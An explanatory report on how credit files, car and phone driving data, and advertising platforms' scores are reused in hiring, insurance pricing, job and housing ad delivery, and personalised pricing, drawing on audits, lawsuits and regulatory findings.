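In 2007, Washington became the first US state to restrict employers' use of credit information. Ten states and three municipalities had such laws by the time Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag wrote *No More Credit Score* (2016), and another 31 states had considered them. The main worry was that credit checks shut out Black and Hispanic applicants, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had warned could be unlawful.

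The bans on pre-employment credit checks may have hurt some of the people they were meant to help. *Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that they lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by three percentage points. Involuntary job losses also rose. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, gives the drop in job-finding as 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7% to 15% of the previous rate. The two results may be consistent, since a fall of three percentage points from a rate of 20%, for example, is a fall of 15%. The estimates come from comparing places, periods and jobs that the bans covered with those they didn't, using a large household survey and state unemployment insurance records.

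Their explanation is that taking away a piece of information does most harm to people about whom employers have little other good information. A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, with ability normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. A signal of precision *p* is an applicant's ability plus random noise with variance 1/*p*. An employer that sees signals with a total precision of *P* can make a best guess of each applicant's ability, and those guesses have a variance of *P*/(1 + *P*). If it hires everyone whose best guess is above 1, the share it hires is

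1 − Φ(√((1 + *P*)/*P*)).

Suppose the credit report has a precision of 1 for both groups. Interviews and references have a precision of 3 for Group A but only 1 for Group B, perhaps because the employer's usual contacts know fewer people in Group B.

| Group | Hired with the credit report | Hired without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| B | 11.0% | 7.9% |

Without the report, the employer can't tell the strong applicants in Group B from the weak ones, so it assumes nearly all of them are close to average, and few meet its hiring standard. Losing the report barely affects Group A. This result depends on the standard being high. An employer that hired nearly everyone would reject fewer people after a ban, because fewer would stand out as bad.

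The model also depends on credit reports carrying real information about work, and the evidence for this is mixed. Dobbie and colleagues found no such information in old bankruptcy flags, and Clifford and Shoag cite earlier research that found no correlation between credit scores and job performance. If the reports are useless, banning them should not make hiring worse. But the rise in involuntary job losses is what one would expect if employers had lost useful information and begun hiring people who suited the job less well. Perhaps parts of the report other than old bankruptcies are informative.

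Another reply to Bartik and Nelson is that they looked at race, while the laws also aimed to help people with bad credit, a different group. Clifford and Shoag found that bans raised employment among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, most of all in better-paid and government jobs. But employers began asking for more education and experience instead, which Clifford and Shoag thought might leave minority applicants relatively worse off.

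There may also have been fewer jobs to apply for. *Unintended Consequences* compared vacancies in occupations that the bans covered with vacancies in exempt ones. An early version of the research estimated that vacancies fell by about 12% in the average county, and a later one estimated a 5.5% fall in covered occupations relative to exempt ones. The comparison is fair only if demand for the two kinds of work would have moved together without the bans. The researchers saw no sign that demand had diverged before the bans, but they could not test the assumption directly.

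None of these studies of bans follows an applicant from a bad credit report to an employer's decision. The household survey records race but not credit, and Clifford and Shoag had credit scores for areas but not for the people who got the jobs. On balance, the evidence that bans did some harm to Black job-seekers is good enough that legislators should take it seriously, but it doesn't show that employers should go back to using credit reports. A state could instead ask employers to show that whatever they use in place of the reports predicts job performance.

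### Driving data from General Motors cars

Credit files have at least long been regulated. Insurers gained access to driving data much more recently, and many of the drivers apparently didn't know.

General Motors' connected-car service, OnStar, had a feature called Smart Driver. In January 2025 the FTC accused the company of enrolling people through a misleading sign-up process, collecting precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles, and selling it without proper consent. The recipients included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for others to use in decisions about them. Insurers used these agencies, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*.

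The best-known recipients are LexisNexis and Verisk, both of which The New York Times identified in 2024, according to *The FTC’s data-sharing order against GM is finally settled*. A class action that spring made allegations against both LexisNexis and General Motors. Texas sued General Motors separately in August 2024, also over sales of driver data to insurers and others.

The FTC finalised its settlement with General Motors in January 2026. The company may not disclose location or driver-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to the emergency services. It must also let people obtain their data, request its deletion and opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with some exceptions.

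The five-year ban depends on who receives the data. With a driver's consent, General Motors could give an advertiser the same record of late-night trips that it may not give to a reporting agency. The FTC called the ban a response to an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust". The order binds General Motors, but no court decided the case, so the FTC's account of what happened remains a set of allegations. The FTC also did not count any higher premiums. It described the data as something that "can be used to set insurance rates".

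### Driving data from phone apps

Arity, a data company owned by the insurer Allstate, allegedly gathered data on 45 million Americans without needing access to their cars. Texas says that Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to put its tracking software in their apps. The state sued Allstate and several Arity companies in January 2025, and WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes the suit as the first by a state attorney general to enforce a comprehensive state privacy law. The New York Times had earlier named Life360, a family location app, and GasBuddy, which finds cheap petrol, among the apps that shared data with Arity.

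Drivers have brought their own case in Illinois, with 39 named plaintiffs and 38 legal claims. According to their complaint, the software collected driving data, including location, routes, speed, hard braking, late-night driving and phone use, along with names, addresses and advertising IDs. Texas alleges that the apps sent the personal details separately and that Arity combined them with the driving data to work out who had made each trip, The Record reported.

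The plaintiffs say that Allstate used the phone data to decide whom to insure and at what price, that Arity sold it to other insurers for their own decisions, and that the companies used it to choose which people to show insurance offers to. If they are right, the same data served both advertising and underwriting, in some cases within the same corporate group.

The software supposedly could not reliably tell a driver from a passenger. For example, a woman might ride a bus to work and back five days a week and drive her car twice at the weekend. If the software logs all twelve trips as her driving, ten of them record how a bus driver brakes, and an insurer might charge her based on the bus driver's habits.

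Whether the drivers consented is also in dispute. Life360 told users that it might share their location for purposes such as "research, tailored advertising, and analytics". Fuel Rewards, another app, mentioned personalised offers. Most people would not think of their car insurance when reading either phrase. Someone could reasonably accept the use of their location for advertising but object to its use in pricing their insurance, and the permission screen did not let them allow one without the other.

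In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. The remaining claims include one that the companies broke the federal wiretapping law and another that Arity reported people's driving inaccurately, in breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Reuters' *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* (2026). At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' facts are true. Judge Jeremy Daniel found it plausible, but did not decide, that the companies collected the plaintiffs' data and made money from it. He also declined to consider the app agreements that Allstate offered as proof of consent, because the plaintiffs disputed which versions had applied and who had accepted them.

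The Texas case has gone less well for the state. In April 2025 a judge ruled that Texas courts had no jurisdiction over two of the six companies the state had sued, Allstate Corp. and Arity 875, because neither is incorporated or headquartered there. An appeals court heard arguments about Arity on 21 May 2026, and the judges seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The dispute is about where Texas may sue, so its outcome will not establish whether the tracking happened as the state describes.

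### Admiral and Facebook

In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral was about to launch a scheme to price cover for first-time drivers partly by their Facebook posts and likes, but it never got as far as using the data. Its software would have favoured drivers who wrote in short, concrete sentences, made lists and arranged to meet friends at a definite time and place, treating these habits as signs of a careful personality. Exclamation marks and frequent use of "always" or "never" would have counted against a driver as signs of overconfidence.

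Facebook stopped Admiral's plan just before the launch. Facebook's rules barred outside developers from using its data to make decisions about eligibility, and Admiral needed Facebook's permission to read the posts. The insurer then used Facebook only to log customers in, and asked them questions instead of reading their posts.

Admiral stressed that the scheme was voluntary and would only give discounts. But if drivers who write carefully get a discount, everyone else pays more than they do, including young drivers who keep their posts private and those who like exclamation marks. Still, insurers charge young drivers a lot because they know so little about them, and some safe ones would have gained. Nobody outside Admiral found out whether the posts predicted accidents.

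### Data, scores and models

The cases have a common pattern, but different things changed hands.

| Case | What moved | What the new buyer wanted to know | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history to motor insurers | Credit files, and new scores built from them | Cost of future claims | Widespread use, well documented |
| Credit history to employers | Credit reports | Reliability or honesty at work | Use documented, value disputed |
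| General Motors to reporting agencies | Raw location and driving data | How risky a driver is | Allegations, settled by an order |
| Phone apps to Arity, then insurers | Raw phone data, then allegedly driving scores | How risky a driver is, and whom to send offers | Allegations in continuing lawsuits |
| Facebook to Admiral | Posts and likes, had the plan gone ahead | Whether a new driver is careful | Plan abandoned |

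In the documented cases, no trained model moved unchanged from one kind of decision to another. Fair Isaac came closest, but it rightly used its experience of credit scoring to train a new model on insurance claims. A buyer with raw data can also train a new model, but a buyer with only a finished score has to accept the outcome the seller chose to predict, and can't see, for example, that ten of the twelve trips behind the score were on a bus.

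Raw data exposes far more of a person's life than a score does, and once a company has it, nothing in the data limits how it is used next. I expect most harmful reuse to start with raw data, because a file of trips or payments is useful to many more buyers than a model built for one of them.

Case reports cannot show how common such reuse is, because cases come to light only when a journalist investigates, a regulator acts or a customer sues. A company that buys driving scores without publicity or complaints does not appear in them. The figures in these reports also do not measure how many drivers paid more. The 45 million people in the Texas suit are those whom Arity allegedly tracked, and the 39 plaintiffs in Illinois are those who agreed to be named in a complaint.

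The evidence is better for credit scores, because the FTC had data on more than a million policies and could compare predicted claims for the same customers with and without the score. A regulator could make a similar comparison for driving data if it required insurers to record, for each policy, where the data came from and what the price would have been without it.

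## What harms arise when scores decide who sees an advertisement or an offer?

An unwanted advertisement is easy to ignore, but scores can also keep people from seeing a job advertisement. Besides any score the advertiser buys, the platform makes its own, which the advertiser doesn't see. The platform predicts how likely each user is to respond to the advertisement and relies on that prediction when choosing who sees it, so an employer can ask to reach men and women equally and still reach mostly men.

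### How an advertisement reaches people

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divided advertising on Facebook into creation and delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text and pictures, sets a budget, picks an objective, such as views, clicks or sales, and chooses an audience. It can select people by age, place or interest, or upload a list of its customers, which Facebook matches to accounts. It can also ask Facebook to build a *lookalike audience* from such a list by identifying what the people on it have in common and finding other users like them.

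Delivery begins when a user in the audience opens a page with room for an advertisement. The platform holds an instant auction among all the advertisements aimed at that user, and the highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, Facebook's owner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

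The estimated action rate is the platform's own score for the user. Its target variable is the action the advertiser wants the user to take, such as clicking.

Suppose a haulage firm bids £2 per click on an advertisement for drivers and aims it equally at men and women. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, and the quality score adds 1p. The advertisement is then worth 7p in each auction for a man and 5p in each auction for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 6p for everyone, the firm wins only the auctions for men, so no women see the job even though the platform predicts they are two-thirds as likely as men to click.

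Competition can have the same effect without any difference in the predictions, because other advertisers may pay more to reach women.

| Situation | Job advertisement's value (men / women) | Best rival's value (men / women) | Who sees the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform predicts fewer clicks from women | 7p / 5p | 6p / 6p | Men |
| Equal predictions, but rivals pay more for women | 7p / 7p | 6p / 8p | Men |
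| Same rivals, and the firm raises its bid to £2.50 | 8.5p / 8.5p | 6p / 8p | Both |

In real auctions, the rival bidders change from moment to moment, so some women would see the job advertisement in every case. The firm would still have no obvious way to tell which cause was responsible.

### Early audits of Facebook and LinkedIn

Lookalike audiences can introduce skew before any auction takes place. In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit brought by fair-housing groups and agreed to change its lookalike tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, postcode and five other profile fields.

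Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Facebook's audience-building tool produced less skewed audiences when it didn't use gender. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, with a different share of men in each, and had Facebook build two audiences from every list, one with the ordinary tool and one with the version without gender. They showed both audiences the same advertisement for Google's search engine. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people reached through the ordinary tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the version without gender. When the list contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%.

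Removing gender made little difference because people's other data are a good proxy for it. When the researchers built a Special Ad audience from a list of Facebook employees, as an employer might do to find similar recruits, the audience was largely men aged 25 to 34. Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove, and the researchers did not accuse it of breaking the settlement, but the remedy was too weak.

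Ali and colleagues studied what happens after the advertiser has chosen its audience. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and found skew from both causes in the haulage example. Advertisements with very low budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men, while identical advertisements with high budgets reached audiences that were under 45% men, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

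Content had a larger effect. With the same target audience and bid, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% men, and one about cosmetics could reach an audience that was over 90% women. To test whether users' reactions caused this, the researchers made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Delivery still varied with the hidden picture. Facebook was apparently classifying images automatically and steering the advertisements before anyone could react.

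The researchers also found large skews in who saw real job advertisements, even though the advertisements were all aimed at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

A platform could reply that it was finding the people best suited to each job, and US employment law allows employers to prefer people with genuine qualifications. To rule out that explanation, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, ran pairs of advertisements for nearly identical jobs at companies whose workforces differed in gender balance. Delivering pizza for Domino's requires similar skills to delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other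 pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

Both advertisements in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, so neither qualifications nor the number of women online could explain a difference. On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the people shown the advertisement for the company that employed more women in all nine trials (three pairs, each tested on three audiences). On LinkedIn, only one trial in nine showed a significant difference, and it was barely significant. Nine tests at the 5% level have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so that result is weak evidence of a difference. However, LinkedIn did not report gender, so the researchers inferred it from users' counties, which left many views unclassified.

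The researchers then asked Facebook to show the advertisements to as many people as possible, rather than to the people most likely to apply. The gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of nine trials. An employer's choice of objective can therefore add to the skew, but Facebook's system produced some of it under either objective.

### Meta's variance reduction system

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled within days. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits when choosing who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act. It also gave up its Special Ad Audiences tool for housing and agreed to build a *variance reduction system*, which corrects skew in who sees an advertisement while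 it is running.

The system first measures who has seen the advertisement. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It then compares the result with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. If one group is getting too few views, the system changes the bids for users on the advertiser's behalf. The gap it tries to close is

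variance = ½ Σ |*E* − *D*|,

where, for each group, *E* is its share of all the advertising views that eligible users received in the past 30 days, and *D* is its share of the views of this advertisement. Suppose women account for 50% of eligible views but 60% of the views of an advertisement for a flat. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, because Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men.

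The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay below a given variance. The consultancy Guidehouse served as the outside reviewer. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met all the targets from January to April 2024 for advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

| Measure | Required share of advertisements | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
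| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Guidehouse also verified compliance for the following four months, but Meta had proposed and paid the reviewer. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no test advertisements of its own.

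Imana and colleagues' 2025 audit was more independent. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products ranging from golf to a hair product associated with Black women, and labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it fell below 5%. Gender variance was mostly small even without the system.

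The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system on. The system would look good almost regardless of its effect, because those advertisements were bound to be close to their own average. But advertisements as different as those for golf and hair products ended up with a similar racial mix, which would be hard to explain if the system did nothing.

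Meta's system worked much less well for job and credit advertisements than for housing. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced for Meta that it had extended the system to both in October 2023, which the settlement didn't require. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label. Black users received 43–44% of the views when the label was housing, but 55–60% when it was credit or employment, not far below the 60–65% without any label. The test covered only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard to advertisements that weren't under court oversight.

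In making delivery fairer, the system also cut the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it than before, a result philosophers and economists call *levelling down*. A landlord advertising a flat on a fixed budget would reach a better-balanced but smaller audience.

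The settlement's terms left other gaps. They counted views instead of people, so showing an advertisement for a flat once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also gave an advertisement with few views the same weight as one with many, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the most-viewed 19% of advertisements uncorrected. In a sample of political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The researchers did not find that Meta had exploited either gap.

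The U.S. government told the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026. The settlement has not obliged Meta to run the system since then, and it is unclear whether the company still does. Meta restricts the audiences that advertisers can choose for housing, jobs and financial products, according to its developer guide, *Ads and Commerce*. Those restrictions can't replace the system, because the early audits found skew even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

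### Newer evidence, and the first rulings

Skew can also affect an advertiser trying to avoid it. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise help for people starting businesses. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, so the agency wanted to reach both sexes equally. It ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024, identical except that one was set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise *conversions*, meaning further clicks on something useful on the agency's website.

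Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men were more likely to click, while women were slightly more likely to then use the site. The researchers couldn't see inside Google's system to confirm the cause, but an agency that chooses "clicks" from a menu may be showing its advertisement to more men without knowing it. The skew was far smaller than in the Facebook tests. In the first campaign, women received 82% as many views as men, which would just pass the four-fifths rule if it applied to advertisements.

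The agency tried splitting its budget equally between campaigns for men and campaigns for women. In the clicks campaign, this lowered men's share of views to 52.2%. However, it cost more per view and left out everyone whose gender Google had not inferred. Earlier research suggests that these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them. A version that included them cost less but gave men 54.7% of the views, a change well within the margin of error. Corpus and Koenecke call this version a useful middle ground. The saving is clear enough, but six weeks of data do not show that the version made delivery more equal.

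Political advertising is skewed as well. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports that men made up 71% of the people who saw far-right parties' advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in Sweden, while women made up 56% of those who saw advertisements from the far left. It is unclear from these raw shares how much of the gap the platform caused, since a party may itself target men.

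A US court is now considering whether skewed delivery can itself be unlawful discrimination. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025, alleging that it steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public universities towards white users. Brookings notes that Princeton researchers had found this pattern even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, published by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, whose lawyers represent the centre. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the steering happened.

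European equality bodies have gone further on jobs. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October and called the practice indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Both cases relied on test advertisements by the campaign group Global Witness, whose method resembled that of the American audits. Neither body can force Meta to change its system, but both held the company responsible for skew that no employer requested. The EU AI Act lists the targeting of job advertisements as a high-risk use.

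### What an advertisement can give away

Some harms arise even if everyone sees the same advertisements, because a company has to infer something about people before it can target them. The FTC's study of data brokers found segments for pregnancy, diabetes and high cholesterol. Another segment, "Rural Everlasting", contained single people over 66 with little education and low net worth. Two others, "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", had high concentrations of Latino and African American people with low incomes. A person who has told nobody about a pregnancy or a debt may object to a company inferring it, even if the company only uses the inference to sell her something.

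Other people can then learn of the inference. A colleague who glances at the woman's screen may notice that half the advertisements are for glucose meters. The advertiser can learn of it too. If an insurer shows an offer only to people in the "Diabetes Interest" segment and gives the offer its own web link, it knows that everyone who applies through that link is in the segment. It could use that label when setting the premium, without having bought the list. Nothing in the audits suggests that insurers do this, but it would be easy, and the applicant would see only an ordinary advertisement. Drivers have made a related allegation that Arity's phone data was used to help choose who saw insurance offers.

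Wrong inferences can also expose people. Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip. If a woman who shops for her diabetic father is labelled diabetic herself, the mistake does not protect her privacy when a colleague or insurer believes the label.

People may also change what they do if they think someone is watching. In his Dutch legal thesis, *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) gives the example of someone who hesitates to look up medical information. He argues that asking for consent is a weak protection because many people click "I agree" to anything a website shows them.

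Organisations can use the same data to help people in need or to exploit them. A charity could use "Rural Everlasting" to find pensioners who qualify for help with heating bills, and a lender could use it to find pensioners who will accept a bad loan. A more accurate score would make both more effective, so the lender would do more harm. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) describes an allegation that Meta's profiles let advertisers target emotionally vulnerable minors. Meta settled the wider lawsuit, over addictive design, for up to $17.1 billion in the summer of 2026, but the settlement doesn't establish that the allegation is true.

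### When the offer is a price

Sending a coupon only to selected customers is a form of personalised pricing. If a shop sends £1 off sugar-free biscuits to people in the "Diabetes Interest" segment, everyone else pays £1 more for the same packet. A shop that estimates what each customer will pay can go further and show each of them a different price.

Whether customers gain or lose from personal prices depends on what the shop would otherwise have charged. Suppose an item costs a shop £4, and one customer would pay up to £10 for it and another up to £6. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging £10 and selling only to the first customer, for a profit of £6. With personal prices, it can also sell to the second customer at £6, and the first is no worse off. If there are instead three customers who would pay up to £6, the best single price is £6, which brings a profit of £8 from the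 four customers. Personal prices then let the shop charge the first customer £10, so that customer loses £4 and only the shop gains.

A customer may be willing to pay £10 because she is rich, because she has no car and no other shop within reach, or because she needs the item for a medical condition. A score that predicts only what she will pay can't show which reason applies, and the shop doesn't need to know.

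In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings on what they called "surveillance pricing". The agency had ordered documents from companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Staff found that these tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements, and that the suppliers had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing stores. In one example, a retailer identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first, which can make them spend more without the retailer changing any price.

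The example was hypothetical, like the others staff gave. The findings are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't show how many shoppers have paid more as a result.

New York responded with a disclosure law, which took effect in November 2025 after a federal judge refused a retailers' group's request to block it. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must generally say so next to the price. The law does not limit what the business can charge. A woman buying biscuits for her father would learn that an algorithm had used her data, but not that it had classified her as diabetic or what the next customer paid. She could still shop elsewhere if she disliked the price, whereas she has no way to respond to an offer she never sees.

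### Why jobs, homes and loans are different

Most advertising probably does very little harm to any one person. If a platform shows football boots mainly to men, a woman who wants boots can easily find them. Advertising also pays for email, translation, news and video that people use for free, and many people prefer relevant advertisements to random ones, as Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledges. This is a good argument for advertising but a weaker one for detailed profiles, because a shop can advertise boots beside a match report without knowing anything about the reader.

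The same argument is less convincing for job advertisements, because a small average loss can include a large loss for one person. Suppose one person is hired for every 10,000 who see an advertisement, and the job pays £6,000 a year more than that person would otherwise earn. Someone who misses the advertisement loses an average of 60p a year, less than the value of the coupon, but one person in the 10,000 loses £6,000 a year and the rest lose nothing.

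Skew in who sees advertisements also accumulates across advertisers. A shopper who misses one coupon may get the next, but a platform that predicts women won't click on one haulage firm's driving jobs will probably predict the same for other haulage firms. If each of a million women misses 100 such advertisements in a year, and one in every 10,000 missed advertisements would have led to a job, women as a group lose 10,000 jobs, mostly to men who saw the advertisements. Each woman has only a 1% chance of having lost a job this way, and she can't know whether she did.

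The same applies to advertisements for homes and loans. A family that never sees a flat in a better school district may live with the result for years, and a borrower who sees only expensive loans may take one without realising that a cheaper lender would have accepted her. Targeting can also reinforce the pattern it started from. If only men see advertisements for driving jobs, only men will click on them, and the platform will have more data that appear to show women aren't interested.

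The extent of this damage is uncertain because the audits recorded who saw an advertisement, and none of them followed people to an application, a tenancy or a loan. Some people who missed a job advertisement on Facebook will have found the job on a recruitment site or heard about it from a friend. A platform could measure the loss directly by showing some job advertisements to a random sample of the eligible audience and comparing who applies.

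## What harms arise when scores set insurance cover and premiums?

In Britain and nearly every US state, it is illegal to drive without insurance. A driver whose score raises her premium can pay it, look for a cheaper insurer or stop driving, but she can't ignore it as she could an advertisement. Insurers can also argue, as advertisers can't, that people who are likely to cost more in claims should pay more. Much of the dispute over insurance scores is about how much this argument justifies.

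### Why insurers price by risk

Insurance spreads losses across many people, which is called *risk pooling*. Suppose each driver has a 5% chance of a £6,000 claim in a year, an average loss of £300. An uninsured driver will lose either nothing or £6,000. Among 1,000 such drivers whose accidents are independent, the average cost per driver will be within about £81 of £300 in 95% of years, and among 100,000 it will be within about £8. An insurer can therefore cover all of them for little more than £300 each.

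Pooling is harder when people have different risks and know it. Suppose five equally large groups have expected claims of £200, £300, £400, £500 and £600 a year. A single premium of £400 covers the cost if everyone buys. But if nobody will pay more than £40 above their own expected claims, the two safest groups leave. The average cost of those who remain is £500, and at that price the middle group leaves too. In the end only the riskiest group has insurance, at £600. Economists call this process *adverse selection*.

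Compulsory cover stops drivers from leaving the market, but they can still leave their insurer. A rival with a score that identifies the safest group can offer that group cover for £220. Once those drivers switch, the first insurer's remaining customers cost £450 on average but pay £400, so it needs a similar score to survive. This is a good reason for one insurer not to give up a useful predictor alone, but a weaker objection to a ban on all insurers, because no rival could then use the predictor to take the safest customers. Hawaii, California and Massachusetts keep credit-based scores out of motor premiums, and drivers there can still buy cover.

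A premium is *actuarially fair* if it matches the claims the insurer expects, given what it knows. In practice, insurers add something for costs and profit:

premium = E[claims | *x*] + costs and profit,

where *x* is the information the insurer uses. The same person can have several actuarially fair premiums, depending on *x*. In the "Diabetes Interest" example, 45 of the 140 people in the segment had diabetes, compared with five of the 860 outside it. If diabetes adds £900 a year to claims, the average extra cost is £289 inside the segment and £5 outside. An insurer that knew only the label could charge people in the segment £284 more and be actuarially fair, even though 95 of them don't have diabetes. With a blood test, the fair surcharge for those 95 would be zero.

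Most US states require something close to actuarial fairness. Their laws ban "unfairly discriminatory" rates, meaning price differences that don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses (ProPublica with Consumer Reports, *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, 2017).

### Should people pay for what they can't control?

The best argument for actuarial fairness is that someone has to pay for the claims. If the £600 group pays only £400, the £200 group pays twice what it costs, and some people in that group are poor. Prices can also change behaviour, since a driver who pays more to insure a fast car may buy a slower one. NAMIC, a US insurers' trade association, argues that matching rates to risk "promotes fairness and improves pricing for all consumers".

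The best argument against pricing by risk is that it charges people for bad luck. Someone with an inherited disease did nothing to cause it and can't get rid of it in response to a higher premium. Charging her more adds a second misfortune to the first. On this view, insurance should pool the bad luck of being a high risk as well as that of having an accident. A 2015 White House report, quoted by The Markup (2020), warned that insurance pricing can raise "serious fairness concerns" when customers can't control the main risk factors.

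A supporter of risk-based pricing can agree that high-risk people need help but argue that taxpayers should provide it, rather than the insurer's other customers. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2024), a study by the insurance regulator for Washington, D.C., suggests subsidies or tax credits to offset some of the effects of wealth on premiums. But a driver who needs her car for work has to pay the premium even if the government never creates a subsidy.

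Control is also a matter of degree. A driver controls her speed, has less control over where she can afford to live, and has none over her age. EU law does not follow the principle consistently either. It bars insurers from pricing by sex but generally lets them price by age, though people choose neither.

### How a district charge becomes a racial gap

Suppose two groups of people drive equally carefully in similar cars. In Group A, 80% live in a district where the insurer charges £300 more, compared with 20% in Group B. The average extra charge is £240 for Group A and £60 for Group B, a gap of £180, although the model has no data on which group anyone belongs to. In general,

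gap = (*a* − *b*) × surcharge,

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each group who live in the district.

Whether claims justify the gap depends on how much it costs to insure a car in the district. Heavier traffic or more theft could raise that cost for every resident, however well they drive.

| Extra claims per driver in the district | Gap that claims explain | Gap left over |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £180 | £0 |
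| £100 | £60 | £120 |
| £0 | £0 | £180 |

Even if a district's claims do average £300 more per driver, that average can mislead insurers. Suppose half its drivers are new and cost £600 more each, while the other half cost no more than drivers elsewhere. An insurer that adds £600 for inexperience and another £300 for the address charges for the same claims twice. An experienced driver there pays £300 extra because her neighbours are inexperienced.

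Someone who thinks people shouldn't pay for what they can't control may object even to the first row, because a careful driver who can't afford to move still pays £300 for local theft and traffic that she doesn't cause.

### Do claims explain the gap between neighbourhoods?

In the 2017 investigation, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums with claims in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that supplied the necessary data. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes how the journalists collected quotes in more than 6,000 ZIP codes (US postal areas) for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. They compared each quote with the average amount all insurers had paid out per car in that ZIP code, using separate curves for mostly minority ZIP codes and for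 the rest.

In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority areas than in white areas with similar payouts. The investigation also found unexplained gaps, but only in the riskiest areas, at 21 of 25 insurers in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. In Chicago, Geico quoted the imaginary teacher $409 a year in a mostly minority ZIP code and $338 in a largely white one, although insurers had paid out less per car each year in the minority ZIP code ($172) than in the white one ($216).

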